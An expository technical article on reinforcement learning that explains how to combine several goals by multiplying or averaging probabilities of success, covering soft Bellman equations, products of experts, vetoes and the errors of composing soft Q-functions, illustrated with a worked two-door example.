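# Combining goals by multiplying or mixing probabilities of success

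## Goals written as probabilities of success

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most of the theory concerns a single reward, but real agents often have several goals. A robot arm, for example, may need to reach a cup without knocking over the vase beside it. The usual way to combine goals is to add their rewards, each multiplied by a weight. Another family of methods expresses each goal as the probability that a course of action succeeds, then combines these probabilities. Multiplying two probabilities represents achieving both goals, averaging them represents achieving either, and subtracting a probability from 1 represents failing at that goal. Reward is the logarithm of the probability of success, so multiplying probabilities adds rewards, while averaging probabilities or subtracting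 them from 1 changes rewards nonlinearly. This raises the practical question of whether an agent that has already learned each goal can pursue a combination without further learning. It also raises the question of whether these operations can aggregate goals in a way that a weighted sum of utilities cannot.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent observes a state s, such as its position in a maze, and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a single number r(s, a) as its reward. In reinforcement learning, a "model" consists of just the transition probabilities and the reward function (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value function V(s) is the expected total reward from following it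 from state s onwards. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Two simplifying conditions will be important later. A problem is deterministic if the current state and action determine the next state, as in a maze. It is undiscounted if a late reward counts as much as an early one.

### The optimality variable

To turn reward into a probability, researchers add one more variable at each step. The optimality variable O equals 1 if the step counts as a success and 0 if it does not, and its distribution depends on the reward:

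P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α)

The right-hand side is the optimality likelihood. The temperature α, a positive number, converts reward into log-probability. A reward of −1 gives a likelihood of about 0.37 at temperature 1, 0.61 at temperature 2 and 0.14 at temperature 0.5, so the same shortfall in reward lowers the likelihood more when the temperature is low.

The idea is older than its current notation. According to *What is value*, Cooper and Shachter turned control problems into inference problems by replacing reward with an auxiliary random variable, and Toussaint and Storkey later extended the method to infinite horizons. The usual modern reference is a tutorial by Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which notes that the exponential may look arbitrary at first. Rewards add up along a path while the probabilities of separate successes multiply,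 so the exponential is used to convert sums into products.

The formula gives a valid probability only if rewards are at most zero. A reward of +1 at temperature 1 would give a "probability" of about 2.7, making the probability of failure negative. If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the largest reward from all of them meets this requirement. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (Kobayashi and Yoshizawa, 2021) builds that subtraction into the definition. Over a fixed number of steps, the shift doesn't change the policy for a single goal, but it will matter when goals are mixed. Levine also shows that one can drop the requirement and treat exp(r/α) as an unnormalised weight, because the calculations only condition on success.

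*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) uses a different link function, the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 for any reward. With this function, the logarithm of the likelihood no longer equals the reward (up to scale), so multiplying likelihoods no longer adds the original rewards.

### From success to soft values

Suppose the agent has some default behaviour, the reference policy π₀. Under it, every path (a whole sequence of states and actions) has a probability P₀(path), the product of the action and transition probabilities along the way. Now condition on success at every step. Bayes' rule multiplies P₀(path) by the likelihoods of all the steps, and these collapse into a single exponential:

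P(path | success) ∝ P₀(path) × exp(total reward of the path / α)

In a deterministic environment with a uniform reference policy and the same number of actions in every state, the path with the highest reward is the most probable. The probability of any other path decreases exponentially with the gap between its reward and the highest.

An agent needs a policy, however, and a policy requires the probability of each action given that everything from here on succeeds. One can find it by working backwards from the end. Let Z(s, a) be the probability that all remaining steps succeed if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π₀ afterwards, and let Z(s) be the same probability before it picks an action. In a deterministic environment where a leads from s to s′,

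Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α) × Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) Z(s, a)

Bayes' rule then gives the policy: the probability of action a given success is π₀(a | s) Z(s, a) / Z(s). Actions that make later success likelier gain probability at the expense of the rest. Writing Q(s, a) = α log Z(s, a) and V(s) = α log Z(s) turns all this into the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

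π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

The middle line replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version, the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials. It approaches the true maximum over the actions that π₀ allows as the temperature falls towards zero, and the average under π₀ as the temperature grows.

The same equations solve a problem that makes no mention of success. Charge the agent for departing from π₀, with a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its policy and π₀. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, where the average runs over the first of them. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For any policy π′ at state s, substituting the third equation for Q gives

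Σₐ π′(a | s) Q(s, a) − α KL(π′ ‖ π₀) = V(s) − α KL(π′ ‖ π)

The right-hand side is largest when π′ = π, where it equals V(s). So the soft value function V is the highest expected reward minus penalty achievable from a state, and the soft Q-function is the same quantity after a given first action. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a known extension to whole paths, which says that without discounting, any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly α times the KL divergence between its path distribution and the optimal policy's.

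When the reference policy is uniform over a fixed set of actions, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) describes this as standard entropy regularisation up to a constant. Much of the literature calls this setting maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

### Desirability as an expected likelihood

Control theorists call the exponentiated soft value, exp(V/α) or exp(Q/α), the desirability of a state or action. Exponentiating the first soft Bellman equation and substituting the second into it, step after step until the end of the episode, leaves no logarithms at all:

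exp(Q(s, a)/α) = E[exp(total remaining reward / α) | s, a, then follow π₀]

In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, desirability is therefore the likelihood of success averaged over what the reference policy would do next, even though the soft Q-function describes the best policy. The identity also makes the Bellman equation linear in desirability. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, derived a linear equation for problems where the agent directly changes the transition probabilities of a chain, subject to a KL penalty. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, derive it for entropy-regularised control in any deterministic system, and remark that the literature seems not to have mentioned this explicitly.

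The identity fails when the discount factor γ is below 1. The first equation becomes Q = r + γV(s′), so exponentiating raises the next state's desirability to the power γ, and averaging desirabilities raised to a power is not the same as raising their average to that power. Levine treats discounting by γ as equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the episode ends with no further reward. This also explains why the identity fails, since an episode that may end at random is no longer deterministic.

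The deterministic case includes text generation by large language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and appending a token has only one possible result. *Q♯* (2025) works in this case because it covers the training of these models after their initial training. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) writes the same identity for text generation, with a reference model as π₀.

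### Two doors

For example, suppose an agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to a room where it chooses between outcomes A and C, and the right door leads straight to outcome B. The temperature is 1, the reference policy is uniform over the available actions, and all reward arrives at the end. There are two goals, with the following likelihoods of success.

| Outcome | Route | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
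|---|---|---|---|
| A | left door, then choose A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | right door | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | left door, then choose C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reward for each outcome is the logarithm of its likelihood, so for goal 1 the rewards of A, B and C are about −0.11, −0.92 and −2.30. The reference policy picks A or C with equal chance behind the left door, so the desirability of going left is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5 for goal 1. The right door leads only to B, so its desirability is 0.4. Goal 2 swaps the likelihoods of A and C, so the desirability is still 0.5 for the left door and 0.4 for the right.

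At the start, the agent's overall desirability is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.45 for either goal. It therefore goes left with probability ½ × 0.5 / 0.45 = 5/9 and right with probability 4/9. Both goals favour the left door, but for opposite outcomes behind it. Once in the left room, an agent with goal 1 picks A nine times in ten, and an agent with goal 2 picks C nine times in ten.

These numbers include the penalty, which is easy to overlook. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026), a paper on image generation, states the identity above but also describes the optimal Q-function as the expected return under the optimal policy. The Q-function in the identity differs from that expected return whenever a real choice remains. For goal 1, the optimal policy in the left room has an expected reward of 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.325. Its KL divergence from an even choice is about 0.368. Subtracting the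 divergence from the expected reward gives about −0.693, which is log 0.5.

The weighting by π₀ also matters here. Some presentations, including Levine's, omit it and write the log-sum-exp as a plain sum. When every state offers the same number of actions, this omission shifts all the values equally. In this example, however, the plain sum would score the left door at 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the right at 0.4, rewarding the left room merely for containing two options.

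### Random and unknown environments

So far, the agent's choices have fully determined what happens next. In a random environment, exact conditioning on success is over-optimistic because it changes the odds of chance events as well as those of actions. The resulting backup is Q = r + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)], in which one very good possible outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones. Suppose a fair coin picks between A and C behind the left door. Given success at goal 1, the coin lands on A with probability 0.9, as if the agent had some control over it, and the left door keeps its score of 0.5. But the door's expected reward is ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1 = log 0.3, which is worse than the right door's log 0.4. Levine describes a fix using variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here the family keeps the true transition probabilities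 fixed and varies only the policy, so the backup becomes Q = r + E[V(s′)]. The left door then scores 0.3, and the agent prefers the right. Ito and Kashima prove that the exactly conditioned policy is the limit of a family of risk-seeking policies, and that in deterministic systems the whole family coincides with the variational solution.

"Over-optimistic" here means relative to expected reward. If 0.9 and 0.1 are literal chances of success and a coin decides between them, going left succeeds half the time, so an agent that cares only about succeeding should go left, while one that cares about the expected logarithm should go right. In random environments, one therefore has to decide whether the likelihood or the reward matters. In deterministic environments, a single plan that maximises one also maximises the other.

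The optimality likelihood is a transformed reward and does not measure the agent's confidence that an action is the best one. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the difference with an example. One action gives a reward of 1, a second gives a fixed reward of either +2 or −2, and many others give slightly less than 1. The agent does not know which reward the second action gives and considers both equally likely. That action has a one-half chance of being the best, so over many rounds the agent should try it once to find out. But its average reward is 0, so with ten actions and temperature 1 the success-conditioned policy picks it only about 4 per cent of the time. The framework takes no account of what the agent might learn, which limits it as a method of exploration but matters less for combining goals in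 an environment the agent already knows.

### Goals as preference distributions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as inference, also writes goals in probabilistic terms. According to *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020), it differs from control as inference, the framework above, mainly in where value enters the model. Control as inference puts value in the likelihood of an extra variable, while active inference puts it in a prior over observations that favours the ones the agent wants. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), the log of the preferred probability equals the reward times a precision (the inverse of a temperature) plus a constant.

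That constant is fixed because preferences over outcomes must sum to one. Goal 1 has likelihoods 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which normalise to a preference distribution of roughly 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. A much harder goal with likelihoods 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 would produce the same distribution. Normalising keeps the ratios between outcomes but discards how likely success is overall. Likelihoods keep that information, which matters when one goal is far easier than another.

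### Four places to combine goals

If two goals are written as probabilities of success, one can combine them at four points in the calculation: the likelihoods, the path distributions, the value functions or the policies.

To combine likelihoods, we compute a new number for each outcome from its success probabilities under the two goals, such as A's 0.9 and 0.1, and then solve the new problem from scratch. To combine path distributions, we first condition on success at each goal separately. Given success at goal 1, the agent ends at A with probability 1/2, at B with probability 4/9 and at C with probability 1/18. For goal 2, the probabilities for A and C are swapped. Multiplying two such distributions and rescaling the result gives a distribution that statisticians call a product of experts.

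An agent may already have value functions stored, in which case it can add or average the soft Q-values of the doors, or do arithmetic on their desirabilities, without any new planning. Combining policies requires even less, only the action probabilities in the current state. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa combine policies, although both of theirs are for the same task. Their robot draws its action with some probability from a policy that reads the sensors, and otherwise from a policy that relies on past actions and so still works if a sensor fails.

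The four need not lead to the same behaviour, because each stage of the calculation drops information from the stage before. For example, the left door has a stored desirability of 0.5 for both goals, but those two numbers don't record that goal 1 needs A and goal 2 needs C. Combining goals at the level of values avoids the work of solving a new problem, but it can't use that detail.

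## Multiplying likelihoods adds rewards

The simplest way to combine two goals is to require both. Give each goal its own optimality variable, O₁ and O₂, and condition on both being equal to 1. If the two successes are independent once the state and action are known, the chance of both is the product of the separate chances:

P(O₁ = 1, O₂ = 1 | s, a) = exp(r₁(s, a)/α) × exp(r₂(s, a)/α) = exp((r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, a))/α)

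The right-hand side is the optimality likelihood of a single goal with reward r₁ + r₂, so the soft Bellman equations apply to it unchanged. Multiplying likelihoods in this way is product composition. *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards* (Kinose and Taniguchi, 2019) derives the same result for any number of goals.

In the two-door example, multiplying the likelihoods gives:

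| Outcome | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Product | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −1.83 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

B is not the best outcome under either goal alone, but it is the best for an agent that needs to meet both. The left door now has a desirability of 0.09 and the right door 0.16, so the agent goes right with probability 0.64. With either goal alone, it would have gone left with probability 5/9.

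A likelihood can also come from a trained model. Kinose and Taniguchi wanted a simulated robot arm to complete a task while imitating an expert. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an action came from the expert, and used that estimate as the likelihood of the imitation goal. The arm's total reward was the task reward plus the logarithm of the classifier's output, and this method outperformed their baselines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) similarly conditions each step on being both optimal and safe, which adds the log-probability of safety to the reward. The learned safety estimate also takes in a summary of the path so far, so whether an action is safe can depend on what came before it.

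### Independence and double counting

The product rule assumes that the successes are independent given the path, but they need not be independent overall. Under the reference policy, the agent reaches A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and it meets each goal with probability 0.45. If the successes were independent overall, it would meet both with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The actual probability is 0.125, because the outcomes that suit one goal tend not to suit the other. The product rule handles this correctly because it multiplies the likelihoods for each outcome before averaging over outcomes.

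For some goals, independence holds automatically. If the path determines whether the robot reached the cup and whether it knocked over the vase, every likelihood is 0 or 1, so the outcomes can't be correlated given the path. When likelihoods fall between 0 and 1, the assumption may be false. At B, each goal succeeds with probability 0.4, so the probability that both succeed could be anywhere from 0, if they never succeed together, to 0.4, if they always do. Independence makes it 0.16. Often the "probability" is only a reward in another form, and there is no data on joint successes to check. Independence is then a modelling choice that makes the combined reward a sum.

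The assumption fails badly when two goals are nearly the same. Suppose a designer adds a third goal that succeeds exactly when goal 1 does. The true chance of meeting all three goals is the same as the chance of meeting the first two, so B should still win. But multiplying all three likelihoods gives 0.081 for A, 0.064 for B and 0.009 for C, so A wins. A also wins if the third goal's likelihoods are only close to those of goal 1. With 0.88 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.12 for C, the products are about 0.079, 0.067 and 0.011.

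An ordinary sum of rewards has the same fault. A designer who lists "keep the vase upright" and "don't break the vase" as separate terms has roughly doubled the weight on the vase, perhaps without noticing. Duplicating a goal changes nothing when its likelihood is 0 or 1, because squaring either number leaves it unchanged. Kinose and Taniguchi's two goals probably partly overlap, since an expert who demonstrates a task is usually completing it. Their combined reward may therefore put more weight on the task than the two separate terms suggest.

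### Weights, sums and averages

To make one goal matter more than another, raise its likelihood to a power:

P(O₁ = 1 | s, a)^w₁ × P(O₂ = 1 | s, a)^w₂ = exp((w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a))/α)

The exponents become the weights in the sum of rewards. An exponent of 2 has the same effect as adding an exact copy of the goal, and an exponent of 0 turns every positive likelihood into 1, so the goal has no effect. If two goals are copies, giving each an exponent of ½ corrects the double counting and restores the original likelihood. Giving a goal a weight of w is equivalent to dividing its temperature by w, so a goal with a low temperature in effect already has a large weight.

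Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, define an event for each objective, "the policy has improved on this objective", whose likelihood is an exponential of that objective's Q-function. They raise each event's probability to a power that expresses the user's preferences. They assume that the events are independent given the state alone, after averaging over the agent's actions, which is not the same as independence given the action. If all objectives share one improved distribution over actions, however, their derivation still leads to the familiar weighted sum. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) had already used independent improvement events and added their log-probabilities.

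Their exponents add up to one, so they take a weighted average of the objectives, whereas plain multiplication takes a sum. The two rank outcomes identically when the goals have equal weights, but they don't give the same policy at a fixed temperature. For two goals,

exp((r₁ + r₂)/α) = exp(((r₁ + r₂)/2) / (α/2))

so summing the rewards is equivalent to averaging them and halving the temperature. With ten goals, summing divides the temperature by ten. In the two-door example, the sum sends the agent to B with probability 0.64. The average replaces the products 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09 with their square roots, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the probability of B falls to about 0.57. That is closer to the reference policy's 0.5, because the penalty for departing from the reference policy counts for twice as much relative to the rewards.

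Adding the rewards is appropriate when the goals are separate requirements, because each one gives the agent a further reason to depart from its default behaviour. If the goals are several estimates of the same requirement, such as the outputs of ten classifiers trained to recognise safe actions, averaging is better because adding would count that requirement ten times.

### Products of experts and the veto

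Multiplying probabilities has a longer history in statistical modelling. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, combines several simple models of the same data, called experts, by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling:

p(x) = f₁(x) f₂(x) … fₙ(x) / Σ_y f₁(y) f₂(y) … fₙ(y)

Here x is a possible data point, such as an image, and the sum runs over all possible data points. Each expert needs to constrain only a few features of the data. In a model of handwritten digits, for example, one expert might constrain the overall shape while others constrain small patches to look like pieces of a pen stroke. The product combines these constraints, so it can be much sharper than any single expert, whereas a weighted average of the same models can't be sharper than its components.

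Hinton describes a procedure that produces the right distribution but is usually too slow to use. Each expert draws a data point independently, and all redraw until all their points match.

Double counting appears here too. Hinton notes that an expert with a weight of 100 is equivalent to 100 copies of it whose hidden variables are tied together. He also says that if the experts have been trained separately, their probabilities need to be raised to a fractional power before they form the initial product. This is likely because each expert has learned to model the same data by itself, so a plain product would be overconfident. When the exponents sum to one, the product is called a logarithmic pool, and combining identical experts returns their shared distribution.

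Multiplying also lets any single goal rule out an outcome, because one likelihood of zero makes the whole product zero. For example, if goal 2 has a likelihood of zero at A, then A's score is 0 even if goal 1 is certain to succeed there.

A finite penalty in a sum of utilities does not have this property. If goal 2 gives A a likelihood of 0.001, A's reward from goal 2 at temperature 1 is about −6.9 and A's product is 0.0009, far below B's 0.16. But if two more goals each give A a likelihood 20 times as high as B's, they multiply A's score relative to B's by 400, and A then scores higher than B. Other goals can outweigh any finite penalty in this way, although they may never outweigh a large enough one in practice.

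A sum of rewards can also veto an outcome if it allows rewards of minus infinity, which is the logarithm of zero. The veto therefore depends on whether penalties are finite or infinite, and has little to do with multiplying versus adding. Vetoes are also risky, because if one goal assigns an outcome zero by mistake, no amount of evidence from the other goals can correct it. And if the goals together veto every outcome, all the products are zero and can't be rescaled into probabilities, whereas finite penalties would still identify the least bad option.

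In *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, Urain, Li and colleagues (2021) built vetoes into a robot arm's controller. It has separate components for reaching a target, avoiding obstacles and respecting joint limits. Each component is a probability distribution over the arm's next acceleration, and the controller searches for the acceleration where the product of these distributions is highest. Close to an obstacle, the avoidance component vetoes accelerations that don't slow the approach enough by giving them a log-probability of minus infinity, and it treats the rest as equally good.

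They compared this with two standard controllers that work out one preferred action per component and add these actions together. With obstacles arranged in a cage, their controller moved the arm to the target in 89 of 100 trials, against 55 and 43 for the standard controllers. In a harder cage, it succeeded in 46 trials, against 5 and 4. All three controllers rarely or never collided, so the improvement was in reaching the target. Urain and colleagues suggest that adding actions ignores conflicts between the components. If one component pushes forwards and another pushes back, the sum may leave the arm stuck, while the product can favour a sideways movement that both allow.

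The second experiment used a veto alongside a finite penalty. A robot arm had to learn to hit a puck to a target position, and it lost 1,000 points of reward whenever its hand struck the table. Three learners started from the same prior policy, which moved towards the puck and avoided the table. One multiplied its learned policy by the prior, another began by imitating the prior, and the third added learned corrections to the prior's best action. The product learner hit the table less often and performed better on average. The imitating learner eventually avoided the penalty by no longer hitting the puck.

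Even so, the product learner had some collisions, and it had more when it could adjust how concentrated its own distribution was. Urain and colleagues attribute this to the prior losing influence. But a prior of exactly zero can't lose influence, because zero times anything is zero. The collisions therefore suggest that the veto was not absolute in practice, perhaps because it applied to one action at a time or because the search over actions was approximate.

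### Multiplying whole-path distributions

Instead of combining the likelihoods and planning again, an agent could start from the path distributions it already has for each goal. Write L₁(path) for exp(total reward for goal 1 / α), and L₂(path) for the same quantity for goal 2. The distributions for each goal alone, and for both together, are

P₁(path) = P₀(path) L₁(path) / Z₁

P₂(path) = P₀(path) L₂(path) / Z₂

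P₁₂(path) = P₀(path) L₁(path) L₂(path) / Z₁₂

Z₁, Z₂ and Z₁₂ are the chances under the reference policy of meeting goal 1, goal 2 and both. The reference distribution P₀ appears once in each line, including the last. If we multiply the first two lines, however, it appears twice, so we need to divide it out once:

P₁(path) P₂(path) / P₀(path) = P₀(path) L₁(path) L₂(path) / (Z₁Z₂) = (Z₁₂ / (Z₁Z₂)) × P₁₂(path)

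The factor in front of P₁₂ is the same for every path, so rescaling the left-hand side to sum to one gives P₁₂. Paths that the reference policy never takes have probability zero on both sides and can be left out. The factor is the actual chance of meeting both goals divided by what that chance would be if the successes were independent. For the two doors, it is 0.125/0.2025, or about 0.62. A value below 1 means the goals conflict under the reference policy.

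The table shows the result for the two doors, where each outcome corresponds to one path.

| Outcome | Reference | Goal 1 alone | Goal 2 alone | Both goals, reference divided out | Both goals, reference counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Dividing out the reference gives B a probability of 0.64, the same as planning from scratch. Leaving it in gives 0.78, because the agent's default behaviour then counts as another goal in the product.

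The error grows with the number of goals. Suppose ten goals are all indifferent between A, B and C. The agent should follow the reference policy and reach B half the time. Multiplying the ten path distributions without correction raises the reference probabilities to the tenth power, and the agent ends up at B 99.8 per cent of the time. For n goals, the correct formula divides the product by P₀ⁿ⁻¹. No division is needed if the goals have exponents that sum to one, since P₀ then appears only once. The division also has no effect when the reference policy gives every path the same probability. Choosing actions uniformly doesn't guarantee this, as the two-door example shows.

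If we apply Hinton's procedure to two agents, each draws paths from its own distribution until their paths match, so the reference policy influences both draws. To condition on both goals, we would instead draw a single path from the reference policy and check it for each success. Kinose and Taniguchi's formula for the combined path distribution and Urain and colleagues' one-step model both include the prior only once. Urain and colleagues' model gives the plain product of policies only when the prior is uniform.

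The proof also holds in random environments. There, P₀ includes the environment's transition probabilities, so counting it twice would also make likely chance events seem likelier than they are. As with a single goal, though, there may be no policy that produces the combined distribution. The result also depends on multiplying the probabilities of whole paths. Multiplying the probabilities of single actions is generally only approximate, because each policy's action probabilities already average over that policy's later choices.

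### Multiplying preference distributions

The preference distributions of active inference can be multiplied in the same way. If each is a likelihood rescaled to sum to one, the product of two is

L₁(x)/N₁ × L₂(x)/N₂ = L₁(x) L₂(x) / (N₁N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the sums of the likelihoods over all outcomes x. Only the normaliser differs from the product of likelihoods. There is no reference policy to divide out, since these distributions describe what the agent wants and not what it tends to do. For the two doors, the combined preferences are about 0.26 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.26 for C, in the same 9:16:9 ratio as the products 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09.

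Normalising therefore matters little when goals are multiplied, because it only subtracts a constant from each goal's reward. The agent would need the discarded information only to decide whether attempting both goals was worthwhile.

A product can also combine both kinds of factor. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) multiplies a normalised distribution over desired end states by likelihoods that represent the costs incurred along the way. For continuous states, the distribution is a density, which can exceed 1, so it serves as a weight rather than a probability of success.

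Active inference has one more term that could be counted twice. Millidge and colleagues split its objective into the expected log-preference and the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. The information term doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. Multiplying two preference distributions adds the log-preferences without changing the information term, but adding two complete objectives would also double the information term.

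## Adding or averaging soft Q-functions to pursue several goals at once

An agent that has learned two goals separately usually has a soft Q-function stored for each. Product composition adds the goals' rewards, and adding their Q-functions too would let the agent act on the total without planning again. With ten learned goals, it would have policies for all 1,013 combinations of two or more. These policies can choose the wrong action, because each Q-function gives an action's value if the agent spends the rest of the episode on that goal alone. The total may therefore include successes that no single plan can achieve together. In the two-door example, both stored Q-functions are higher for the left door, although an agent that needs to meet both goals should go right.

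### The covariance between successes

In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, let L₁ and L₂ be the likelihoods of the two goals over the rest of a path. With expectations taken under the reference policy, the desirability of action a for both goals together, and the product of the two stored desirabilities, are

Z₁₂(s, a) = E[L₁L₂ | s, a]

Z₁(s, a) Z₂(s, a) = E[L₁ | s, a] × E[L₂ | s, a]

The agent needs the first quantity. Adding the Q-functions multiplies the desirabilities, which gives it the second. The difference between them is, by definition, a covariance:

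Z₁₂(s, a) − Z₁(s, a) Z₂(s, a) = Cov(L₁, L₂ | s, a)

If the paths that suit one goal tend to suit the other, the covariance is positive and the sum of the Q-functions underestimates the action's value. If the goals conflict, the sum overestimates it. The sum is exact when the covariance is zero, for example when one goal concerns a robot's horizontal position, the other concerns its vertical position, and the reference policy moves the robot independently in the two directions.

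For the left door, the true desirability for both goals is 0.09, but the product of the stored desirabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the covariance is −0.16. For the right door, both calculations give 0.16. An agent that adds its Q-functions therefore goes left with probability 0.25/0.41 ≈ 0.61, while one that plans from scratch goes left with probability 0.36. Mixture composition avoids this problem because the expectation of a weighted average is the weighted average of the expectations.

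### Averaged Q-functions are always optimistic

Many methods average the rewards instead of adding them, which gives a combined likelihood of L₁^w L₂^(1−w) if goal 1 has a weight w between 0 and 1. Hölder's inequality then gives the direction of the error:

E[L₁^w L₂^(1−w)] ≤ E[L₁]^w × E[L₂]^(1−w)

To see why, divide each likelihood by its own expectation, so that both have an expectation of 1. The weighted geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their weighted arithmetic mean, and here the arithmetic mean has an expectation of exactly 1. The geometric mean therefore has an expectation of at most 1, which is the inequality. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

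Q_w(s, a) ≤ wQ₁(s, a) + (1 − w)Q₂(s, a)

where Q_w is the true soft Q-function for the averaged reward. The two sides are equal when the ratio of L₁ to L₂ is the same on every path that the reference policy might take after the action.

With equal weights, averaging the stored Q-functions gives desirabilities of 0.5 for the left door and 0.4 for the right, but the true values are 0.3 and 0.4. The composed policy therefore goes left with probability 5/9 instead of the correct 3/7. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would pick the wrong door.

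The inequality also holds in stochastic and discounted problems. A soft Q-value is the highest expected reward minus penalty that any policy can achieve. If the policy is fixed, its value under the averaged reward is the average of its values under the two goals. But each stored Q-function is for the policy that is best for its own goal, and these policies can differ. The average of the stored Q-values is therefore at least as large as the soft Q-value for the averaged reward.

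This argument also explains why sums can err in either direction. Adding two Q-functions lets each goal use its own best policy, which raises the total, but it also counts the penalty for departing from the reference policy twice, which lowers it. Without a penalty, sums always overestimate too.

The table shows both methods for the left door, with goal 1 paired with three different second goals. All three have a stored desirability of 0.5.

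| Second goal (likelihoods at A, C) | Added Q-functions | True value for the sum | Averaged Q-functions | True value for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 2 (0.1, 0.9) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Indifferent (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Copy of goal 1 (0.9, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stored values are the same in every row but the true values differ, so no formula that uses only the doors' stored values could get all three rows right.

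### Measuring the error by how much the policies disagree

The missing information is available one step later. In the left room, an agent with goal 1 picks A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, and an agent with goal 2 does the reverse. Multiply the two agents' probabilities for each action, take square roots and add up the results:

√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6

This is also the ratio of the left door's true desirability, 0.3, to the averaged estimate, 0.5. The match follows from the formula for the optimal policy. In the left room each policy is π₀ multiplied by the goal's likelihood and divided by its desirability, so

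Σₐ √(π₁(a) π₂(a)) = Σₐ π₀(a) √(L₁(a) L₂(a)) / √(Z₁Z₂) = 0.3 / 0.5

The averaged Q-function therefore overestimates the left door by −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The correction ranges from zero, when the two policies are identical and the sum of square roots is 1, to infinity, when they have no actions in common and the sum is 0.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, turned this relationship into a bound for problems with many steps. They used the Rényi divergence of order ½, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

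D(π₁ ‖ π₂) = −2 ln Σₐ √(π₁(a) π₂(a))

At temperature 1 and with equal weights, the true Q-function lies between the averaged one and the averaged one minus C\*, where

C\*(s, a) = γ E[½ D(π₁ ‖ π₂ at s′) + maxₐ′ C\*(s′, a′)]

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation with disagreement as the reward. C\* is the total disagreement that an adversary would collect by steering the agent towards the states where the two policies differ most. The statement of the lemma omits the factor of ½ that appears in its proof, which makes the bound looser but still correct. With the factor, the lower bound for the left door equals the true value, ln 0.3. Without it, the bound is ln 0.18.

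A second result bounds how much the agent loses by following the composed policy. This loss depends on C\* in the states that the composed policy visits, so disagreement elsewhere matters less. In the two-door example, the policy's expected reward minus penalty is about 0.03 below the best possible, while the bound (with the factor of ½) is about 0.28. Haarnoja and colleagues say the bound is likely to be quite loose.

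They infer from the bound that random policies combine better than deterministic ones, since two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence. The example supports the claim that random policies combine better. With the rewards fixed, averaging overestimates the value of the left door by 0.76 at temperature 0.5, by 0.51 at temperature 1 and by 0.29 at temperature 2. At temperature 2 the averaged values of the two doors are equal, and at higher temperatures the composed policy favours the right door.

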